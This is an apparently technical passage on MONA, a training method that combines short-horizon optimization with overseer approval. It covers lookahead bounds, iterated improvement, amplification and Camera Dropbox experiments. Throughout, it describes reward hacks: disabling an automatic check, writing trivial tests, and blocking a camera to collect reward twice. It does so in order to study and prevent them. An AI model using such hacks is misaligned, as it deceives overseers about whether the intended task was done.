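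The overseer can also get help from other people or from AI systems. A panel or research project can spend far longer on a rating than the agent has to act, because the agent needs the ratings only during training. For Move 37, a panel might spend a week analysing a position that Lee had to judge in minutes. The agent's performance then depends on what the panel can foresee, even though the person who commissioned the panel may understand much less.

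Delegation requires the overseer to trust the people or systems that make the forecasts. A better predictor of recorded outcomes may lead the agent further from what the overseer wants, as the traders did in the loan example. Delegation also takes a lot of resources. Filan asked whether MONA might need fewer resources than ordinary training, because it does not pass rewards back through earlier steps. Lindner agreed that this saves some computation but thought that producing the approval would probably use more resources than it saved.

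## Looking several steps ahead before using the forecast

An agent depends less on the overseer's foresight if it works out the next few steps from actual rewards and uses the forecast only for what comes after them. In *k-step lookahead*, the agent starts from its current state s₀ and looks for the plan that maximizes:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(k−1) · r(s_{k−1}, a_{k−1}) + γ^k · V̂(s_k) ]

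Here V̂(s_k) is the forecast for the state the agent reaches after k steps. If outcomes depend partly on chance, a plan has to include an action for each situation that may arise. When k = 1, the agent is greedy over the forecasts, as in the earlier sections. If k covers the whole task, the agent no longer uses a forecast and optimizes total reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

With two steps of lookahead, the driver finds the 22-minute route through the tunnel, which the one-step agent misses. In the software project, the two-step agent refactors, continues and earns 10 instead of 7.

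An agent can complete a plan that is longer than its lookahead. A two-step agent values starting the four-step plan from the previous section at 10 · (1/2)² = 2.5, because in its forecast the overseer takes only the last two steps. That is less than the 3 from ordinary work, so the agent doesn't start the plan. A three-step agent values starting the plan at 5, so it starts the plan and completes it.

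### The M-step variant of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues define a version of MONA with an adjustable horizon M:

π(s_i) = the action that maximizes E_π[ Σ_{j=i}^{i+M} γ^(j−i) · r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1}) ]

Taken literally, this adds up M + 1 rewards and leaves the approval undiscounted. But the accompanying text describes an agent that plans M steps ahead, with ordinary MONA as the case M = 1. A formula that fits this description adds M rewards and the discounted approval of the last of the M actions:

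E_π[ Σ_{j=i}^{i+M−1} γ^(j−i) · r^I(s_j, a_j) + γ^(M−1) · r^A(s_{i+M−1}, a_{i+M−1}) ]

When M = 1, the formula reduces to r^I + r^A. If the approval r^A is a forecast of γ · E[ V̂(s′) ], the formula is k-step lookahead with k = M.

A smaller discount factor would also shorten the agent's horizon, but it would reduce the weight of later rewards gradually. M-step MONA applies only ordinary discounting to rewards within the window and gives no direct weight to rewards beyond it.

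When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the window can still have an indirect effect. With M = 2, an action's score depends on what the agent does at the next step. Training shapes that next action using rewards up to one step past the current window, so a reward just outside the window can influence the present action. Farquhar and colleagues find this indirect effect hard to predict but expect it to be more benign than direct optimization over a longer horizon. An agent that computes a fresh plan in each state avoids the effect, because it chooses the plan's later actions only for the current window.

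### How lookahead discounts the forecast's error

As in Singh and Yee's bound, let ε_V be the largest difference between V̂ and the optimal state values V*. Looking ahead k steps multiplies the forecast by γ^k, so forecast error changes a plan's score by at most γ^k · ε_V. The total loss then depends on how often the agent replans.

Suppose that the agent takes only the first action of each plan and then plans again. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* points out that this agent is a one-step greedy agent with a better estimate. After the first action, k − 1 steps of the plan remain, and their best total score, U(s₁), takes the place of V̂(s₁). If the forecasts at the end of the plan were exact, U would equal V*. Errors of up to ε_V there, discounted by k − 1 steps, change U by at most γ^(k−1) · ε_V. Putting this smaller error into Singh and Yee's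 bound gives:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γ · γ^(k−1) · ε_V/(1−γ) = 2γ^k · ε_V/(1−γ)

Now suppose that the agent carries out all k steps before it plans again. Let L be its largest loss from any state where it makes a plan. Forecast errors can make it choose a plan that is worse than the best one by up to 2γ^k · ε_V. It then starts again from a new state, k steps later, where it can lose at most L:

L ≤ 2γ^k · ε_V + γ^k · L

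Solving for L gives a bound of 2γ^k · ε_V/(1−γ^k). At γ = 0.99 the two bounds are:

| Lookahead k | Replanning at every step | Carrying out each plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 ε_V | 198 ε_V |
| 10 | 181 ε_V | 19 ε_V |
| 50 | 121 ε_V | 3 ε_V |

Lookahead slightly reduces the loss from each mistake for the agent that replans, but it can still make a mistake at every step. It must look ahead about 70 steps to halve its loss bound. The agent that carries out its plans relies on the forecast only once every k steps. In an undiscounted task of 100 steps with k = 10, the agent that replans can also lose far more, up to 180 ε_V compared with 18 ε_V for the agent that carries out each plan. Neither agent needs a forecast in the last ten steps.

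The difference between the bounds can reflect a real difference in losses, because an agent that replans after every step may keep putting off useful work. Suppose that working earns a reward of 0.018 per step, idling earns nothing, γ is 0.99 and k is 10. The forecast for a state is 0.01 too high if the agent idled ten steps before reaching it, and 0.01 too low if the agent worked then. Idling at the start of a plan gives up 0.018 in reward but raises the discounted forecast by 0.0181, so the best-looking plan is to idle once and then work nine times. An agent that carries out the whole plan before making another idles once every ten steps and loses about 0.19 in total. An agent that replans after every step idles, then makes the same plan again, so it never works and loses 1.8. Both losses are almost as large as their bounds allow.

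*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which combines lookahead with learned values to control simulated robots, states the smaller bound for a controller that replans after every action. The idling agent is a counterexample, since it replans and loses almost ten times what that bound allows. The bound is correct for a controller that carries out each plan in full before replanning.

Robot controllers usually replan at every step, which lets them respond when a movement doesn't go as predicted. Bhardwaj and colleagues include such prediction errors in a bound for lookahead. The terms for errors in the controller's model grow with the lookahead length k, while the term for errors in the forecast shrinks, so the best k depends on which of the two is more accurate. Since both errors are usually unknown, their algorithm blends the estimates from every lookahead length up to a limit and relies less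 on the model as the learned values improve. A MONA agent that trains in the real task has no such model, so model errors arise only if it trains in a simulator or plans with its own predictions.

Lookahead also reduces the effect of the overseer's own poor play. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that looks ahead over the exact values of a policy does at least as well as that policy. If V̂ estimates the overseer's values V^μ to within ε_V, and G is again the overseer's largest gap to the optimum, the bound for an agent that replans is:

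V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ γ^k · G + 2γ^k · ε_V/(1−γ)

The overseer's continuation now matters only from step k onward, because the agent has already optimized the earlier steps. At γ = 0.99, 50 steps of lookahead reduce the first term from 0.99 G to about 0.61 G.

### What Theorem 3.2 assumes

Theorem 3.2 of Sun and colleagues bounds the loss of a k-step agent by a constant times γ^k · ε_V/(1−γ^k), and the constant is 2 in their proof. For an agent that carries out whole plans, the proof compares the agent with an optimal policy over k steps, then repeats the comparison from the state where those steps end.

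However, the theorem assumes that a single fixed policy is optimal over k steps from every state. If such a policy exists, an agent that follows it is always carrying out a best plan, so replanning would give it no reason to switch plans. The smaller bound then holds with or without replanning.

Sun and colleagues assume that the policy class contains a policy that is optimal over the planning horizon from every state, and they give a table with a separate entry for every state as an example of such a class. But even a table may not contain such a policy. In the idling example, the best ten-step plan from every state is to idle once and then work nine times. A fixed policy that follows this plan from one state must work in the next, where the best plan again begins with idling. So no fixed policy is optimal over ten steps from every state.

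Sun and colleagues also infer that a k-step agent beats the one-step agent by at least (γ/(1−γ) − γ^k/(1−γ^k)) · ε_V, which is about 90 ε_V at γ = 0.99 and k = 10. This guarantee doesn't hold for every task, because they subtract an upper bound on the k-step agent's loss from a loss that the one-step agent incurs only in some tasks.

Their two-row example, in which the one-step agent loses 99, shows how much lookahead can help. With the same wrong estimates and k = 2, the best-looking plan from the upper row is to stay there for one step and then move down. An agent that carries out this plan in full spends every other step in the lower row and loses about 49. An agent that replans at every step always postpones the move down, so it stays in the upper row and loses nothing. Replanning does better here, despite its worse bound, because the move the agent keeps postponing is a mistake.

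### Experiments with imperfect oracles

Sun and colleagues tested lookahead with an algorithm called THOR (Truncated Horizon Policy Search). They trained an expert with TRPO-GAE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded a batch of its runs. They then trained a value estimate, the *oracle*, on these recordings and did not use the expert again. The oracle only roughly approximated the optimal values, because the expert was not necessarily optimal and its runs covered only part of each task.

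THOR adds the change in the oracle's estimate to the reward at each step, then trains a policy to maximize the sum of these adjusted rewards over a window of k steps. The oracle's intermediate estimates cancel in the sum, leaving the actual rewards and the oracle's estimate for the last state. Sun and colleagues compared THOR with TRPO-GAE, which optimizes over the whole task without an oracle, and with AggreVaTeD, a version of AggreVaTe that corresponds to k = 1. They ran every method with 25 random seeds and tuned only k.

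Three of the simulated tasks had a small set of discrete actions and gave no reward until the agent succeeded:

- In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, THOR with k > 1 did much better than AggreVaTeD. When Sun and colleagues limited attempts to 200 steps, which made it harder to reach any reward by chance, windows of 50 and 100 steps also clearly outperformed TRPO-GAE.
- In Mountain Car, AggreVaTeD already did well on average. Longer windows, especially k = 10, gave a much higher value for the mean plus one standard deviation, so some of the runs did considerably better.
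- Sun and colleagues also used a version of CartPole with sparse rewards. Across the discrete tasks, performance generally rose with k, and windows much shorter than the task could beat TRPO-GAE.

The other four tasks had continuous actions: balancing a single and a double pendulum, again with sparse rewards, and controlling the simulated robots Hopper and Swimmer. In the larger of these tasks, the recordings covered far fewer of the possible situations, so the oracle was less accurate. AggreVaTeD learned very little, and THOR needed a window of about 20% to 30% of the task's length to perform well. This fits the theory, in which a less accurate forecast requires a longer lookahead.

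THOR also beat TRPO-GAE when its window was as long as the whole task. At that length, the oracle's estimates do not change which policy is optimal, so some of THOR's advantage came from easier learning. Shorter windows also made the results vary less between runs. None of these tasks tests reward hacking, because Sun and colleagues judged success by the same reward that the agent was trained to maximize.

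*Plan Online, Learn Offline* shows that lookahead can also depend on forecasts. With a short lookahead and no learned values, a simulated humanoid on the floor could quickly sit up but failed to find the sequence of movements for standing. It consistently stood up with the full method, which adds learned values and uses uncertainty about them to guide exploration.

### Why one more step can make the agent worse

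Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step task in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. The agent chooses between an upper and a lower path at the start and has no further influence. These rewards, for instance, produce the two totals:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

Without any forecast, a one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A three-step agent sees all the rewards and takes the upper path.

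Having no forecast is the same as forecasting zero for every state, which is wrong by up to 100 here. For an undiscounted task of T steps, the bound for an agent that replans is 2ε_V · (T − k), so the second step of lookahead lowers it from 400 to 200, but the actual loss rises from 0 to 182. The bound limits only the worst-case loss, and the one-step agent lost nothing because the action with the highest first reward happened to be the best one. Only a window that covers the whole task is sure to do at least as well as every shorter one.

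A good forecast would prevent this reversal. With exact optimal values, an agent chooses the upper path at any k.

Lookahead can also do harm while the agent is still changing its behaviour. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* considers mixtures of an old and a new policy, as in Kakade and Langford's method. If the new policy is one-step greedy over the old policy's exact values, any mixture is at least as good as the old policy. If the new policy looks ahead two or more steps, only a complete switch is guaranteed to be at least as good in every task. In the software project, an agent that makes each decision by the two-step policy with probability 10%, and by the overseer's policy otherwise, earns about 4.96 on average, slightly less than the overseer's 5, because it sometimes starts refactoring and then usually abandons it.

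### Reward hacks that fit inside the window

Within a window of k steps, training again credits earlier actions with later rewards, so an agent can learn a reward hack of up to k steps even if the overseer sees no merit in the first step. In the earlier example where finishing the refactoring disables the automatic check, an agent trained with a two-step window refactors to get the reward of 10. Both of MONA's language-model tasks last two steps, so using a two-step window would be ordinary reinforcement learning. In the test-writing task, the agent would again gain from writing trivial tests that its code can easily pass.

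The agent can also find a hack that is longer than the window. A four-step hack with the same payoffs as the four-step plan needs only three steps of lookahead, because the overseer's forecast for the third step is already high enough. Farquhar and colleagues note that the preparation for a long hack could also happen to earn a high reward within the window, but they consider such accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones the agent has an incentive to seek out. They generally expect a longer horizon to produce a more capable agent with more potential for multi-step reward hacking, and their Camera Dropbox gridworld shows both tendencies.

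The bounds can include this cost. Suppose that the recorded reward differs from the intended one by up to α at each step, and that V* and ε_V refer to intended value. A plan's score then contains up to k reward errors. For an agent that replans at every step, the bound becomes:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γ^k · ε_V/(1−γ) + 2α · (1−γ^k)/(1−γ)²

At γ = 0.99, increasing the lookahead from one step to ten lowers the first term from 198 ε_V to 181 ε_V but raises the second from 200 α to about 1,900 α. The longer lookahead gives a better guarantee only if α is less than about a hundredth of ε_V. A designer therefore has reason to look further ahead when the recorded reward is much more trustworthy than the overseer's forecasts, as in a game with exact rules.

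Keeping k at 1 does not avoid the problem if each step is very long. An agent that writes and runs a whole program in one step can carry out a hack that would otherwise take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it.

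## Repeating the improvement with updated forecasts

The agent can also improve beyond what a single step allows by repeating the step. After the first round of training, the overseer makes new forecasts that assume the improved agent will choose the later actions, and the agent trains again on those.

In the software project, the first round produces an agent that takes the routine way, tests at B and would continue at C. The second round's forecasts assume that this agent carries on:

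| Round | Who acts after A in the forecast | Routine | Refactor | The new agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | First agent | 7 | 10 | 10 |

A third round changes nothing, because 10 is the best possible result.

With exact forecasts, the agent after n rounds does at least as well as following the best n-step plan and then letting the overseer take over. It falls short of the optimal value by at most γ^n · G, where γ is the discount factor and G is the overseer's largest shortfall from any state. In a task of T steps, the agent is optimal after T rounds.

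Another round thus has much the same effect as another step of lookahead, but the credit for later rewards comes from the overseer's forecasts. A two-step agent learns to refactor because training credits its first action with the recorded 10, whereas an agent in its second round refactors because the overseer expects a good result. If the 10 comes only from a disabled check and the overseer forecasts intended value, refactoring still scores low at A and the agent keeps to the routine way.

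### Forecasts that assume the agent continues

Farquhar and colleagues write that the approval in their main experiments assumes the agent will continue. Their Theorem C.4 assumes a fixed expert instead, so it does not directly cover those experiments.

Part of the guarantee carries over. Suppose the overseer imagines one particular agent, with policy ν, and forecasts that agent's action values to within ε throughout training. The bound for a single round then holds with ν in place of μ:

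V^π(s) ≥ V^ν(s) − 2ε/(1−γ)

The trained agent falls short of the imagined one by at most 2ε/(1−γ). How it compares with the overseer depends on whether the imagined agent would do better than the overseer. In the test-writing experiment, a frozen language model rates each test for validity and correctness, so the ratings do not change as the agent becomes a better programmer. Training on such ratings is a single round of improvement, whatever continuation they imply.

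If the overseer revises the forecasts during training, the agent's training target keeps changing. As the agent shifts towards the actions with the highest forecasts, it also changes how it would act in later steps, and this changes the correct forecasts. The process is policy iteration in many small, overlapping rounds.

The process can stall. Suppose the agent has learned to test at B, and at C it would continue with probability p and otherwise abandon the work. Refactoring is then worth 10p + 2(1 − p), which is more than the 7 for the routine way only if p is above 0.625. If p starts at 0.5, an overseer who forecasts the current agent exactly values refactoring at 6. The agent then takes the routine way and keeps getting 7, because it never reaches C and so gets no training there that would raise p.

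An overseer who expects the agent to learn might instead forecast 10. The agent then starts to refactor and earns only 6 on average at first, but it gets training at C and ends up earning 10. If it cannot learn the work at C, the optimistic forecast leaves it earning 6. Policy iteration avoids this dilemma because each round improves the choice in every state, including states that the current policy never reaches. A designer can imitate this by starting some training runs at C.

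The overseer could also update the forecasts by letting the agent finish the task in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues place this near the unsafe end of their list of constructions. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the only protection is that the agent cannot learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. In the project with the disabled check, the simulated agent would collect the 10, which would raise the forecast for refactoring to 10. The second round would then teach the agent the hack that the first round had avoided.

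### How errors add up over rounds

In a single round, the agent's largest gap to the optimum is at most γ times the previous policy's gap, plus 2ε/(1−γ). Writing G_n for the gap after n rounds and applying this repeatedly gives:

G_n ≤ γ^n · G_0 + (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) · 2ε/(1−γ)

Over many rounds, the first term shrinks towards zero and the sum in brackets grows towards 1/(1−γ), so the bound on the gap approaches 2ε/(1−γ)². In a task of T undiscounted steps, the corresponding limit is εT(T + 1).

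Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that total reward lies between 0 and 100. With ε = 0.1, one round can add as much as 20 to the gap. As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches 2,000, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. Even if the overseer starts with an optimal policy, the bound passes 100 in the sixth round. Keeping the loss from forecast errors below 5 requires an ε of 0.025 for one round and 0.00025 for an unlimited number of rounds.

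The limit is tight. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer and Lesner (2012) present a task, which they credit to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in which policy iteration attains the limit. They state the limit for errors in state values, so it is 2γε_V/(1−γ)².

The task has a row of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1, the agent has nothing left to do. In every other state, it can move one state down without a penalty or stay and receive one, which is larger in states further from 1. The best policy always moves, and the process starts with that policy.

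In the first round, small errors make staying in state 2 look as good as moving, so the agent may stay there forever. The second round's forecasts assume this agent, so they correctly show that an agent who enters state 2 will get stuck. Moving from state 3 to state 2 now looks costly, and with equally small errors, staying in state 3 looks just as good despite its higher penalty. The new agent leaves state 2 correctly but gets stuck in state 3. For γ = 0.99 and errors of 0.005, the mistake develops like this:

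| Round | State where the agent gets stuck | Penalty per step | Total loss from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.020 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.63 | 63 |

The loss approaches 99, although no forecast is wrong by more than 0.005, because each round corrects the previous mistake but introduces one that loses more. This requires the errors to move to a new state in every round and always make the wrong action look better there. That is unlikely unless something makes the overseer's errors shift as the agent's policy changes.

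Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, say it is well known that approximate policy iteration does much better than this limit suggests. They point out that the limit grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1−γ), so even the limit on the loss per step grows without bound as the horizon gets longer. For tasks in which every policy keeps returning to every state, they derive a limit on the average loss per step that stays finite. Apart from a term for imperfect optimization, it is 2ε_V/q, where q is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Because q is at most one divided by the number of states, a task with a million states and errors of 0.1 has a limit of at least 200,000 per step, so the result does not help with large tasks.

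### Policies that cycle and policies that settle

With exact forecasts and finitely many states and actions, policy iteration ends at an optimal policy. If the forecasts have errors, the agent may switch back and forth between policies indefinitely. Suppose it can use either of two tools for each project, and the first earns 0.015 more. The overseer knows the faults of whichever tool is in use, and so rates that tool 0.01 too low and the other 0.01 too high. When the agent uses the first tool, the second looks better by 0.005, and the agent switches. In the next round, the first tool looks better by 0.035, and the agent switches back.

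If the process does settle, a much better bound applies. Let π be a policy that is greedy over forecasts of its own values. No action looks better than the one π takes, so with errors of at most ε, no action can really be better by more than 2ε. By the performance difference lemma, an optimal policy's gain over π is a discounted sum of π's advantages, each at most 2ε, so:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

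In the example with ε = 0.1, this lowers the limit from 2,000 to 20. The bound also no longer depends on the overseer's original gap G. The stalled agent in the software project does not qualify, because at C it still abandons the work half the time even though continuing has the higher forecast.

In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) derive a bound of the same form for a related measure of error, and report that the process converged in all of their experiments. They also show that without convergence, the worst error of any round need not determine the bound. Each later round multiplies an error's weight by γ, so a policy whose values are hard to estimate does only temporary damage. They describe this decay as very rapid, but at γ = 0.99 it takes 69 rounds to halve an error's weight.

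### Smaller steps and sequences of policies

Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* mixes a little of the new policy into the old one. This prevents the reversals because each round raises average performance. The algorithm stops when the new policy's estimated advantage is too small.

The method needs less coverage from the data than full greedy steps do, but Scherrer shows that the bound on the final policy's loss still contains 1/(1−γ)² and that the method can need vastly more rounds. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 could take around 11 trillion rounds, even with perfect coverage, and no overseer could revise the forecasts that many times. Full greedy steps approach their own bound, which requires broader coverage, after about 1,300 rounds. Scherrer notes that a fixed mixing probability, such as 10%, works well in practice,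 but then there is no proof that every round is an improvement.

Scherrer and Lesner found another remedy, which is to keep the old policies. Their agent takes its first action by the newest policy, its second by the one before, and so on through the last m policies before starting again. The forecasts in each round assume that this whole sequence continues. In the row of states, an agent that looped over its policies would pay the penalty once, and the next policy in the sequence would then move it on. The long-run limit becomes 2γε_V/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)), and at γ = 0.99 it falls quickly as m grows:

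| Policies in the sequence | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19,800 ε_V |
| 10 | 2,071 ε_V |
| 100 | 312 ε_V |
| No limit | 198 ε_V |

A developer can easily store a hundred versions of an agent, but it is harder for an overseer to forecast what they will achieve when they take turns.

If a task has a fixed number of steps, a simpler way to use several policies is to train one for each step, starting with the last and freezing each before training the one before it. Each forecast assumes that the agent will follow the frozen policies in later steps, so each step adds at most 2ε to the loss, and T steps add at most 2εT. For 100 steps this bound is 200ε, compared with 10,100ε for repeated rounds over the whole task. In the software project, the agent would learn to test at B and continue at C before the overseer scored anything at A. The designer must be able to start the agent in late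 states, and must guess which of those states it will reach once its earlier steps are trained.

### One round against many in offline learning

Experiments in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings of some other policy, suggest that extra rounds of improvement can do harm in practice. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one round with many on D4RL, a collection of recorded data, mostly from simulated robots.

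Their one-step method estimates the action values of the policy that made the recordings and improves on that policy once. Their multi-step method repeats this, each time using the same recordings to estimate the newest policy's values and then improving on that policy. A third method, the most common in earlier work, alternates between very small updates to the values and to the policy. All three keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. In one variant, for example, the agent draws several actions from an imitation of the recorded policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

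The best of the one-step variants beat the best previously published iterative result on 10 of 16 datasets, tied on one and lost on five. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran all three methods with the same code on nine datasets, with ten random seeds each. One step was best or practically level on seven. D4RL scales its scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100:

| Robot and source of the recordings | One round | Several full rounds | Many small updates |
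|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Walker, half-trained and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

The iterative method often began to learn and then collapsed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons. The first is *distribution shift*. As the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, fewer of the recordings are relevant to it, so its values become harder to estimate. The second is *iterative error exploitation*. Each round selects actions whose estimated values are too high, and the errors grow because the next round reuses the same data and starts from the previous estimate.

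Iterating did better on the random data. A random policy is a poor starting point, so the policy is still weak after a single improvement step. But a random policy also tries many different actions, which makes later policies easier to evaluate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore recommend iterating when the dataset is large and covers many actions, and taking a single step when the recorded policy is already fairly good but its data covers fewer actions.

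Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, reached a similar result with a different algorithm. They expected it to be a baseline that iterative methods ought to beat, but it was competitive on part of D4RL and sometimes better than anything published. Some later work repeats the improvement. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes implicit Q-learning, a follow-up by Kostrikov and colleagues that still extracts the policy only once. Its value estimates follow the equations for optimal values instead of those for the recorded policy, so the improvement is repeated inside the value estimate.

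An overseer who has done well in their own work but knows little about the alternatives is in a situation like the one where one step of improvement did best. The comparison is limited because the recordings in these experiments never change, whereas an overseer can study each new agent before forecasting its values. The results are mainly evidence against updating the forecasts without new experience.

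### Improving the overseer together with the agent

*Iterated amplification*, Christiano's proposal for training approval-directed agents, uses each round to improve the overseer too. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described a version for answering questions in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018):

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
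3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.
4. The process starts again with harder questions and the improved model.

The person and the copies together form an overseer that is more capable than either alone. In the 2018 version, the model imitates this overseer. In the approval-directed version, the overseer instead rates actions and the agent takes the highest-rated one, which adds a step of policy improvement. An overseer of the software project could ask one copy how much code the refactoring would affect, another how often the agent finishes jobs of that size, and a third what the client would pay for the result.

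Each round then changes two things in the bound. The forecasts assume a better continuation policy, and the largest error, now ε_n, may differ from round to round:

G_{n+1} ≤ γ · G_n + 2ε_n/(1−γ)

Suppose the error starts at 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If the help halves the error each round, the errors from all rounds together add at most 40 to the gap, and their effect eventually fades. If the error stays at 0.1, the bound rises to 2,000, as before.

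Christiano expected agents and overseers to start simple and become more capable together. He thought this would work if the simple overseers approve of handing over to more powerful ones and can tell which changes are improvements. The overseer then only needs to be somewhat more capable than the agent at each stage, rather than able to judge a far stronger agent from the start.

The 2018 paper tested the idea on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a simple program in the person's place. The models never saw the correct answers, yet they performed competitively with models trained on those answers. The tasks split cleanly into smaller ones, and the program split them without mistakes. The results therefore show that the training process can work, but not how well it works when a person makes errors.

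Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei compare amplification to training Go programs, where a network learns to imitate the results of its own search. Those programs also learn from who won each game. Amplification has no such external reward, so if the person habitually splits questions badly, nothing corrects the habit and every later model inherits it. The copies may also share the agent's blind spots. If the agent overestimates how often it finishes a refactoring, its copies will probably give the overseer the same wrong number.

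### Whether the forecasts stay accurate

The multi-round bounds assume a fixed limit on the error, but each round moves the policy to be forecast further from the overseer's own. Overseers know from experience how their own projects turn out. In the second round they have to know how the agent's projects turn out, and by the tenth the agent's habits come from nine rounds of changes. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that long tasks make oversight harder by bringing agents into states that people know less well. Training also favours whatever the overseer overrates, so an overseer who keeps the same misconceptions from one round to the next can produce the pattern that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in offline learning.

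The agent has no incentive to develop behavior the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA to keep the agent to strategies that experts understand. Each round reinforces only actions whose benefit the overseer could foresee, so the overseer has had reason to think about every change. This safeguard works better for single changes than for combinations, because an overseer may have understood fifty changes one at a time and still be unable to predict how an agent with all fifty will handle a new project.

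A better agent can also be easier to forecast. When an agent finishes only half of all refactorings, the overseer has to work out whether it will finish this one. If it finishes 99%, a forecast of success is nearly always right, even if the overseer can't explain how the agent does it. Based on 100 earlier projects, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 5 percentage points for the agent that finishes half and 1 for the agent that finishes 99%. But an agent that has learned to disable the check can also have a 99% record.

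One more round can make the agent worse than its predecessor by at most 2ε/(1−γ), so the designer can run the round, test the new agent on real tasks, and go back to the old one if performance has dropped. Testing after every round stops losses from building up as they do in the row of states, as long as the tests cover the states where the new agent fails. However, it brings outcomes back into the process, because the designer now selects agents by their results. Choosing between two agents after each round selects for high measured performance far less strongly than rewarding every action by its outcome does, but a designer who ran thousands of rounds and always kept the agent with the higher score would again be selecting for whatever raises the score.

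## Experiments with forecasts of different quality

The bounds limit how much an agent can lose through forecast errors, but its actual loss depends on the task. Farquhar and colleagues varied the errors directly in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world where they could set the noise in the forecasts and the agent's horizon.

### Noise and horizon in Camera Dropbox

The agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera at the far end of the bottom row watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The recorded reward is 1 for every box that enters the hole, minus 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can collect the reward twice if it uses one box to block the camera's view, pushes the other into the hole, and then pushes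 in the first.

Farquhar and colleagues also wrote down the reward they intended, which is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. They computed an optimal policy for this reward and used its state values as the approval. To simulate a worse overseer, they added normally distributed noise with mean zero to these values. They call the noise's standard deviation ε, which corresponds to σ in the notation used so far.

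With exact forecasts, an agent with a horizon of one step does not learn to block the camera. The forecasts are based on a well-behaved policy taking over, and that policy gains nothing from a blocked camera. It must either clear the view or push in one box unseen and then lose 0.01 per step until the episode runs out. Blocking the camera therefore lowers the forecast. A one-step hack would remain possible. If the approval covers only the next state, as in Theorem C.4, an agent that started with the camera blocked and the last box beside the hole would still push the box in, because the recorded reward of 1 comes within that step.

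Farquhar and colleagues then varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps:

| Forecasts | Behaviour as the horizon grew |
|---|---|
| Exact | Intended behaviour at one step, then more and more hacking |
| Noisy | Failure at short horizons, with more noise requiring a longer horizon for good performance |
| None | Failure until the horizon was fairly long, but less hacking than with very noisy forecasts (σ = 0.9) |

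Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at at least one horizon. This supports the paper's claim that noisy foresight can work well, but only if the designer picks the right horizon. To find that horizon by trial and error, the designer would have to recognize the hack when it appeared, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize it.

Noise of σ = 0.9 is extreme for this task. A move in the wrong direction often lowers the total reward by just 0.02, for the move and the move back, so a one-step agent choosing between that and the right move would be wrong about 49% of the time. About a quarter of the forecast errors are also larger than the reward for a box. This may explain why the agent hacked less with no forecasts at all, since noise can make some states with a blocked camera look attractive, while a forecast of zero everywhere favours no state.

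The bounds for k-step lookahead do not apply directly to the longer horizons in this experiment, because the algorithm, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, adds the approval at every step within the horizon instead of only at the end. It can therefore count the same later reward more than once.

They also trained neural networks on the task with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Heath reports the final rates from the data released with the paper:

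| Training | Intended behaviour | Hacking | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA with exact forecasts | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |

To test whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never happen to try it, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch, so the change in incentives was enough by itself to stop the hacking.

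Another version had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. On larger grids, the agent needed a longer horizon for both the task and the hack.

### Forecasts learned from data

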